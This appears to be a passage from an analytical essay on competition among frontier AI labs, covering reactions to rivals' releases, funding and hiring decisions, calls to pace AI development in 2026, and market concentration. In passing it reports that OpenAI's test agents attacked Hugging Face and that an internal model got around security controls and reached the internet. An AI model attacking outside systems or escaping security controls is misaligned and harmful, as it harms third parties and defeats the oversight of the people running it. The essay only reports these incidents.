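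Amodei's story about recruits describes a plausible way for one lab to influence another, but he runs the company that benefits from the story, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Better evidence would be an internal record from another lab showing that managers adopted a particular precaution because they were losing recruits to Anthropic. The critics need the same kind of evidence, such as an internal schedule that OpenAI brought forward because of a Claude release.

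The founding of Anthropic is easier to judge separately from its founders' earlier work on GPT-3, because the models they had already trained and the published scaling laws would have existed even if they had stayed at OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the people who knew most about scaling and might have had a longer lead over Google. Their departure probably sped up the race somewhat, because two labs now had that knowledge and had to compete for customers. It also made OpenAI less likely to end up alone at the frontier.

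A longer lead might have let OpenAI be more cautious, as Amodei had hoped when he wanted to scale up GPT-3 and hold back its release. But although he had helped build that lead, he couldn't decide how OpenAI would use it. In June 2020, the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

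## How competitors reacted

AI companies rarely release internal records, so neither Anthropic's critics nor its defenders can show what other labs decided to do because of it. But lawsuits and leaked memos have exposed a few such decisions at other companies, and public announcements provide some evidence about the rest. A company's reason for reacting matters to the argument about a single winner. It may have believed that one developer would end up dominant, or it may have been losing customers to a better product or worrying about a rival's plans.

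The table lists the main cases up to 2025 in which a company spent more, moved faster or gained a new competitor.

| What happened | Reaction | Delay | Reason given at the time | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015: Altman hears that DeepMind will make counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits | OpenAI raises its founding team's pay by $100,000 a year | One day | To show staff that OpenAI would take care of them | A rumoured plan |
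| By June 2019: Google is ahead in training large models | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | A month after a key email | Microsoft was "multiple years behind" | Rivals' research and a Google product |
| 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Google declares a "code red", then merges Brain and DeepMind | Three weeks, then under five months | A threat to search; faster progress | A successful product |
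| The same release | Musk sets up xAI | Just over three months | To offer "a third option" | A successful product and a field of two |
| May 2024: Sutskever leaves OpenAI | He co-founds Safe Superintelligence | One month | To work without commercial pressure | Probably OpenAI's direction |
| September 2024: Mira Murati leaves OpenAI | She founds Thinking Machines Lab | Five months | To make AI easier to understand and adapt | Unclear |
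| April 2025: Meta's Llama 4 model disappoints | Meta makes enormous offers to rivals' researchers | Two months | Superintelligence was "coming into sight" | A weak product and a large expected prize |
| 18 November 2025: Google releases Gemini 3 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | 13 days | "A critical time for ChatGPT" | A successful product |

Ten weeks after the first case, Musk told Brockman to raise OpenAI's pay offers further. His reason, which is not among those above, was that one developer would dominate all the others.

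### A rumour in 2015 and an email in 2019

In the first case, any reaction by DeepMind must have been to a plan, because OpenAI had no product and had not yet announced itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Altman wrote to Musk a few hours before the launch. He had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it", and that it had been cornering people at a machine-learning conference. He asked to add $100,000 to $200,000 to everyone's yearly pay. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

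Altman was passing on hearsay about DeepMind, and the one DeepMind offer that Brockman later listed was below OpenAI's new salary. OpenAI raised salaries by 57% in response to this rumour, but it is less clear how strongly DeepMind had reacted to OpenAI.

The evidence about Microsoft is better, because the US Department of Justice obtained an internal email for its antitrust case against Google. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates a message headed "thoughts on OpenAI", according to Confino (2024). Quartz reported that Scott had at first been "highly dismissive" but became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap with Google in training models. ITPro's *Internal emails reveal the fear that prompted Microsoft's OpenAI investment* quotes his estimate that Microsoft was multiple years behind in the scale of its machine learning.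 Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* reports that Nadella forwarded the message to the chief financial officer. Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI the following month.

Scott feared that Microsoft would fall behind several strong teams. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft invested in OpenAI over fears of Google's AI dominance*, he worried about the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and complained that Gmail's autocomplete was "getting scarily good". A software company could have had these concerns without expecting anyone to gain control of the world.

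The published email is heavily redacted, so it may leave out other motives, and it doesn't show when Microsoft first thought of investing. Microsoft and OpenAI already knew each other, since Altman had sent Musk draft terms in 2016 under which Microsoft would supply OpenAI with $60 million of computing for $10 million. Still, the email is good evidence of why Microsoft wanted a much bigger deal in 2019. That deal gave Google a stronger competitor, which made Google less likely to be alone at the frontier.

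### Two code reds

Google declared a code red over ChatGPT in December 2022, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of search, according to Fortune (2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and Pichai said the combination would significantly accelerate its progress in AI.

Search advertising was Google's main source of income, and a company defending that income would probably have reacted much the same way whether or not it expected AI to have a single winner.

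OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Hassabis from building AGI alone, but the success of their product led Google to merge its two main AI teams and put him in charge. This reaction sped up the race and gave him something closer to the single team he had always wanted, at least within Google.

Three years later, Google's Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Some of the postponed projects were supposed to help OpenAI break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025), so OpenAI was giving up revenue to improve its models. A week later, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Fortune conference that a big part of the response was to "push on the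 rate" at which the models improved.

This is the clearest of the eight cases in which a lab pushed its models forward because of a rival's release. OpenAI moved people to the product that Google was threatening, and in the memo it also delayed its work on agents.

A race can evidently continue this way even if nobody in it expects a permanent winner. The belief that there would be one may still have helped to start the race, because people who feared that Google would win alone founded OpenAI, the lab that made ChatGPT. If so, much of the belief's effect came through companies that didn't need to share it.

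### Insiders who left to compete

Some people reacted to a leading lab by leaving to start their own. Anthropic's founders did this in 2021, and other former OpenAI leaders founded three more labs over the next four years.

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a television interview in April, he complained that OpenAI had become a closed, for-profit ally of Microsoft and said he would try to create "a third option". He was therefore reacting to two strong competitors, and he joined a race he considered dangerous while calling for a pause.

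Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In its launch statement, the company promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressures, which suggests that the founders disliked how other labs were racing. But it also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her stated aim of making AI systems easier for people to understand and customise didn't depend on who would win.

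In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, an outstanding opponent deterred most people from entering a winner-take-all contest. These founders faced such an opponent in OpenAI, which they knew from the inside, and entered anyway. They either thought they could still catch up or didn't think they had to.

The new labs also gave richer companies more places to recruit from. After Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg assembled a new superintelligence team at Meta. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive told employees that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. Meta also reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

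One researcher's career shows how much pay had changed. Brockman wrote in 2016 that Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and was concerned about the pay cut he would take at OpenAI. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Tulloch, by then a co-founder of Thinking Machines, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed this. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta that October. If the report was right, the offer would have paid him up to about 300 times as much per year as he earned in 2016.

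OpenAI reacted much as it had in 2015. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo published by *Wired* that the company was "recalibrating" pay.

Zuckerberg came closer than Google or Microsoft to acting on a belief about the prize. In September 2025 he said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow was the greater risk. In the Tullock contest, a rival that raises its estimate of the prize spends more for the same reason. But he could have thought this without expecting a single winner, because Meta would also lose a great deal if it came fifth in a market that four other companies shared.

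### A safeguard that depends on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, which describes how the company tracks and prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. In announcing the update, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

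OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, according to Fortune (2025).

In an invented example, OpenAI requires a safeguard level of 80 out of 100, and a rival releases a dangerous system at 30. The last condition would let OpenAI lower its requirement to 31. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not respond by going below OpenAI, so the two couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But one careless lab without such a clause could lead every other lab to drop almost to its level.

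The condition about overall risk might not prevent this. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little danger and a third even less. Each lab could then truthfully claim that lowering its own safeguards would hardly matter, even if the labs together made the world considerably less safe.

OpenAI's clause concerns what a rival has released, so OpenAI could use it without any belief about who will dominate. It would apply in a field of ten equal developers as much as in a race with one likely winner. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly ties some of its precautions to what competitors do. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment would help outsiders by giving them a dated and explained record of a lab lowering its safeguards because of a rival.

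### What the order of events can show

Timing can rule out a cause much more easily than it can establish one. ChatGPT can't explain Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, for example, because ChatGPT came out three years after the investment. But a company that acts soon after an event may have planned the move beforehand.

When a competitor acts very soon after an event, the short delay can be evidence that the event didn't prompt the action. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios. Such contracts usually take longer than a few hours to negotiate, so OpenAI was probably already in talks. Anthropic's loss may have affected when OpenAI signed, or how much the department wanted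 the deal, without being the reason OpenAI sought the work.

Nobody seems to have published a statistical study of whether labs bring releases forward when a rival launches a model. Such a study would have to allow for coincidence. If a lab has four rivals, and each launches a notable model every three months, independently of the others, at least one of them will launch in the week before the lab's own release about 27% of the time, and in the two weeks before it almost half the time. A few examples of models that came out close together are therefore very weak evidence that labs react to each other's launches.

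GPT-5.2 shows that a study would also need evidence of why a company released a model when it did. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after Altman declared the code red. GPT-5.1 had come out three months after GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 followed only one month later, which looks like a response to Gemini. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. She had an obvious interest in denying that OpenAI had rushed.

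The release date OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 came out would help settle this by showing how many days OpenAI saved, if any. Test schedules would show whether it saved them by working faster or by testing less. A lab might also move a launch by a few days just to draw attention away from a competitor, which would affect news coverage but hardly change the pace of research.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

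The same timing problems apply when labs appear to slow each other down. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training for about two weeks. By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

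Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, therefore can't have started the slowdown. He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
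2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that having independent evaluators was a great idea and that "we will do the same", The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. His words leave little doubt that the essay prompted the pledge. But he also wrote that the need to slow down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the essay probably didn't change his mind about slowing down.

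Altman matched the easiest commitment, which was to admit evaluators. A lab can do that and still release models as fast as before. Competitors can also easily find out whether a lab has admitted evaluators, but its pace is harder to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators could eventually check the pace from inside, which is why Amodei put them first.

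Musk and Hassabis also backed the call to slow down. Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Nadella supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of organisations should not control AI. The investor David Sacks and some AI commentators questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express.

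Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The charge had some basis, because Amodei wanted to slow down without losing the American lead. *The New Indian Express* applied the model by Roussel and colleagues and concluded that the essay described a race in which the leader pauses while the other side keeps going.

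Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The pause was a bigger sacrifice than accepting evaluators, but the incident gave OpenAI a reason for it unrelated to Amodei's essay.

Google didn't visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had recently taken charge of Google DeepMind, attributed the faster releases partly to AI's role in its own development. So Google may have sped up because its tools had improved, whether or not its rivals were pausing. Still, its behaviour shows that Hassabis's endorsement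 had committed the company to little.

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay. Besides the training delay, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving future models. He wanted a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the delay was limited and that smaller research projects continued.

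A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. OpenAI had probably prepared most of this apparent reply before it saw Amodei's essay, even if he affected the day it came out. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already published a new safety framework on 18 November, and that its chief scientist had proposed a common measure of AI capability on 22 November. OpenAI's essay also appeared on ChatGPT's fourth birthday. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic's essay, which credited OpenAI in a footnote with assessing the risks of internal training and use as early as that summer.

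According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards, and that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. It wanted shared standards so that careful labs wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Both companies were describing a trust dilemma and asking for a way out of it. In an earlier post, Altman had also warned that AI could go badly if power became concentrated in one person or company. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of a single winner, and Altman was now using that fear as a reason for caution.

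Sceptics thought the leading labs wanted to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that only rich, established companies could afford to follow the rules he wanted, so start-ups would fail. If that is right, the proposals would slow the race but make the field more concentrated.

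Audit costs might keep new companies out, but Amodei's proposed waiting period would make it harder for any one lab to pull away from its closest rivals. The waiting period would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a lab slightly behind could keep using its own models for research while the leader waited.

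## What funding or joining a lab adds

Founders and chief executives made most of the decisions described so far. A donor, an investor or a job applicant has much less power over a lab, and may reasonably think that if they stayed away, somebody else would supply the money or do the work. Career and donation advisers call this replaceability. If backers and staff are replaceable, someone who funds or joins the likely winner doesn't make it more likely to win.

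### Backers who were worried about AI

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety work, was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million and included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn has corrected critics who count the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried among the first-round investors, pointing out that he bought $500 million of non-voting shares later. That was about four times the size of the first round, but it gave him no formal say in how Anthropic used the money.

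The best-documented case is a grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the organisation, a grant-maker that Moskovitz helped to fund, recommended giving the lab $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week.

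Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership with OpenAI than through the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. This comes close to a strategy built around a single winner, since the funder picks a likely leader in order to influence it. But Open Philanthropy thought DeepMind also met its criteria, and it didn't predict that either lab would dominate.

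It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy therefore had close personal ties to OpenAI when it expressed its high opinion of the lab's leaders.

Outsiders can't tell what the board seat achieved. Someone on the funder's side later wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another person recalled hearing that the seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret.

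The same defender of the grant, who had reread correspondence from 2016, thought that without it other donors might have given more, and OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors. A critic answered that without the grant, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms, or might have run out of money before it had an impressive result.

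The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For a lab that already has $100 million, the same $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%. The defender rejected the comparison. He had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, and had seen investors put in money because they liked its story and its smaller milestones.

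*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argues that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from Open Philanthropy's grant. It says the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but too small to matter much to OpenAI. The claim that it was too small now looks doubtful, since the grant was nearly as large as Musk's $38 million. The endorsement could still have helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI.

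### Tallinn's defence and Wei Dai's refusal

Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so he thinks venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. He can give away more when he is richer. And his investments do best if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks safety work most needs his money.

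He is sure that Anthropic could have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better price. Karen Hao concluded that nobody else would have spent so heavily on scaling before ChatGPT, which gives some reason to doubt this. But she was writing about billions of dollars, and well-known founders could probably have raised $124 million.

Tallinn also thinks Anthropic's founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right, backers like him changed the terms on which the lab began, even if they didn't change how much money it had. Anthropic might have released products sooner if venture capitalists had owned more of it.

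His third reason is a better argument for owning AI shares than for funding a new lab. An investor could also profit from fast progress by buying existing shares in a chipmaker or a large technology company. That money would go to the previous shareholder and add much less to what the labs could spend.

Tallinn concedes to his critics that it's plausible Anthropic could recruit its first employees more easily by pointing to investors who shared their concerns. He also hesitated because investing would signal approval, and he discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky before going ahead. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

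Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans or taking part in something he thought raised the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. All of these reasons could still apply even if someone else bought the shares he declined.

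### How much delay one backer can cause

An invented example shows how the chance of being replaced affects what a backer's money adds. A backer supplies 20% of a lab's first round. If the backer declines, there is an 80% chance that others will fill the gap within three months, with any time in that period equally likely. The lab waits to start work until the round is complete or three months have passed. It needs two years to build its first model with all the money, or two and a half years with 80% of it, because it then works at 80% of the speed.

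If others fill the gap, the lab loses a month and a half on average. If they don't, it loses three months waiting and six more because it works more slowly. The expected delay is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 3 months.

Now suppose the backer's name reassures other investors, so that without it they have only a 50% chance of filling the gap. The expected delay rises to 5.25 months. If the missing endorsement also has a 25% chance of delaying the lab's second round by six months, the expected delay rises by another 1.5 months.

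| Situation | Chance that others fill the gap | Expected delay if the backer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Investors are plentiful | 95% | 1.9 months |
| Basic example | 80% | 3 months |
| The backer's name attracts others | 50% | 5.3 months |
| It also speeds up the second round | 50% | 6.8 months |
| Nobody can replace the backer | 0% | 9 months |

In this example, the endorsement more than doubles the backer's effect for the same amount of money. A famous backer who wants to influence a lab without speeding it up would therefore be better off investing quietly, though the founders may want the endorsement more than the money.

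These delays affect one lab, not necessarily the whole field. If the lab is well behind the leader, slowing it down by three months doesn't directly delay the world's most capable model, but it leaves the leader with one fewer close rival for longer. Declining to fund a challenger can therefore slow the race and make the field more concentrated. Only funding the leading lab is likely to both speed up the race and make the field more concentrated.

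A backer can also add money to the field when the lab would have raised the same amount without it, because the investors it replaces may put their money into other AI labs. Suppose the backer's 20% is $20 million, and a venture firm that would otherwise have supplied it puts a quarter of that sum into other labs. The field gains $5 million in the 80% of cases where the backer was replaceable and the full $20 million in the rest, for an average of $8 million.

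### Scarce and replaceable staff

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that might do a lot of good, argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) that an employee at a leading lab can make a difference even if many others applied. It points out that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do less. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent.

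The size of the difference depends on the job. If a lab can replace an ordinary engineer in a month with someone 95% as productive, it loses the equivalent of 2.75 months of the engineer's work over three years. If it takes a year to replace a rare researcher, with someone half as productive, the lab loses 24 months of work over the same period. Google, OpenAI and Meta have competed for people like Ilya Sutskever and Andrew Tulloch because they believed these people were similarly hard to replace.

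An average employee has a small effect on a large company. If Anthropic's rate of progress were proportional to its 5,300 employees, one person working for a year would move the company ahead by about an hour and 40 minutes. The figure could be lower, because computing power also limits progress, or much higher for someone with an important idea. A lab that hires from a rival also slows that rival down, so the move may affect who is ahead more than how fast the field advances.

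### Influence from inside against added speed

80,000 Hours thinks a job at a frontier lab could be one of the best available to somebody worried about AI, but could also be very harmful. It recommends roles in safety research, governance and information security, where people can use better models and more computing power than outsiders and can talk directly to decision-makers. It thinks the overwhelming majority of other jobs, including those in sales and marketing, speed up the development of dangerous systems by making the company more successful.

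Its rule of thumb is not to do work that mainly speeds up progress, but it allows exceptions, such as when a particularly responsible company might reduce the danger by getting ahead of careless ones. Anyone who accepts that exception has a reason to strengthen one lab relative to the others.

80,000 Hours also thought that training larger models was the work most likely to speed up progress, and that refining models after their initial training mattered less. Labs have since gained a great deal from teaching models to reason at this later stage, so a job refining models is no longer clearly safer.

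A critic who tells software engineers never to join a frontier lab doubts that insiders have much influence. New employees may not see the most sensitive information, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, so they may wait too long for conclusive evidence. Commercial pressure also affects which safety research a lab supports, and the lab can often use the results to sell a better product.

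The critic also objects that an applicant who argues "if I don't take the job, someone worse will" has to believe they would be no better than the next candidate at making AI more powerful, but noticeably better at making it safe. Both can be true of a safety specialist, but are less likely to be true of an engineer who trains large models and cares about safety.

Pay can weaken an employee's willingness to leave. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Before joining Anthropic, one of its first employees prepared for this kind of pressure by writing down what would make them quit. They ruled out their pay and pledged donations as reasons to stay. But a reader asked whether Anthropic's 2026 change to its scaling policy met one of the conditions for quitting, which shows how hard it is to write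 conditions clear enough to tell when they have been met.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one decision to join a lab. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He estimates a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and he thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it is that somebody else might do so anyway.

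He nonetheless thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic, and that his own work could be worthwhile even if the company did harm overall. He assumes by default that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company needs a specific reason to expect their own work to have the opposite effect.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. They might come to think alike, or hesitate to criticise the company, and some would be more useful in government or at another lab. He accepts that he is adding to the problem. Figures for revenue or computing power don't show this kind of concentration, but it matters if people expect one careful lab to win and that lab isn't careful or doesn't win.

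### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research could soon become largely automated and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

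The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Carlsmith, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early count of signatories by company, with staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn. The last column shows how much longer a year's work would take if every signatory left and the company's speed were proportional to its headcount.

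| Company | Signatories | Share of staff | Extra time for a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 40 days |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 13 days |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | 7 days |

Many signatories were senior, so the real delays could be much longer. But a walkout by the most worried employees would probably hurt Anthropic most, and could help whichever rival had the fewest such employees.

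On the day of publication, the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories and their 70 comments into *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was adding to the race. Axios described the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

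Some comments were also about who would end up in control. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few hands, and wanted a mechanism that didn't "let one actor own the future". Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported tools for slowing down but wanted the United States to keep its lead. People could therefore sign the letter without expecting a single winner or agreeing on whether one would be bad.

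The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories disagreed with one another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft for the danger. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and helped attract signatures.

The letter is weak evidence of why people work at these labs. Only about 6% of the signatories had left a comment by the end of the first day, and employees who weren't worried had little reason to sign. The surveys behind 80,000 Hours' advice don't show why people join either, because they asked people 80,000 Hours considered experts whether others should take such jobs. A useful survey would ask a random sample of staff whether, when they joined, they expected one lab to dominate, and whether they would have joined without that expectation.

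### When many people reason alike

Each backer in a funding round can be right that others would replace them but wrong about what would happen if all of them declined. Suppose five people each supply 20% of a lab's first round. If one declines, outsiders have an 80% chance of replacing that person, and the expected delay to the lab is three months. If all five decline, outsiders have only a 30% chance of replacing them, which leaves a 70% chance that the lab never opens.

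Tallinn grants that this criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone whose reasoning matches their own. He adds that his policy of investing in AI and donating the proceeds resembles the policies of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. If several funders follow the same policy for the same reasons, judging each of them separately is misleading.

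Wei Dai, whose refusal Tallinn had cited as an example of this theory, replied that he wasn't relying on it. Because people differ so much in values and attitudes to risk, he suspects hardly anyone's choice is tied to anyone else's in the way the theory requires. He prefers ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

The argument about groups can hold without the theory. Investors talk to each other and applicants read the same career advice, so a public refusal can change other people's decisions through ordinary influence. A career adviser's choice also differs from an applicant's, because thousands of people may follow the same recommendation.

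If a whole group refuses to take part in AI development, the effect depends on whether outsiders would take its place. If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic, the lab would still have opened even if every safety-minded investor had refused. Carlsmith similarly doesn't think that treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma obliges Anthropic to shut down alone, because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does.

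When a group withdraws from a lab, it also changes who is left. One defender of working at frontier labs argued that if everyone concerned about AI avoided them, the main effect would be to leave the labs with researchers who cared less about the risks, rather than to delay their work. A thousand careful researchers could slow a lab far more than one could by leaving, but they could also have far more influence over it if they stayed and acted together.

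Staff could avoid some of the drawbacks of quitting on their own by making a conditional promise, for example to stop work on more powerful models only once half of their counterparts at every leading lab had promised the same. Nobody would have to give up a job merely to help a rival lab, and each signature would make the next more valuable. Employees of competing labs managed to organise a joint statement in the July letter, but it didn't commit any of them to stop.

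## Market data: whether AI has become more concentrated

Fear of a single winner has led to new labs, while rising costs favour the richest ones. Market figures show the net effect so far, but the result depends on whether one counts models, computers or customers. Google, for example, owns more AI chips than any other company, but businesses use its models less than those of Anthropic, which rents nearly all its chips.

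### Who has the best model

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives harder tests more weight. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead between early 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

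The Decoder takes this as a sign of fiercer competition, but a new top model can come from the company that was already leading. By Epoch AI's scores, six new models reached first place between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and June 2026, and five of them were OpenAI's. The other was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led for 23 days in November and December 2025, when Altman declared his code red. Epoch recalculates its scores as new results come in, and its slightly older figures also put Google ahead for two weeks early in 2026. On either set of figures, the leading company changed much less often than the leading model.

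The same scores show how far each company's best model was behind the leader's.

| Company | Points behind, August 2025 | Points behind, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Google | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| xAI | 2.9 | 12.4 |

One company led at first, with four others close behind. Anthropic then caught up with it, while the other three fell further behind. Small differences in score mean little, because the uncertainty around a top score runs from about three points below it to eight or nine above. A company also looks weak just before a major release.

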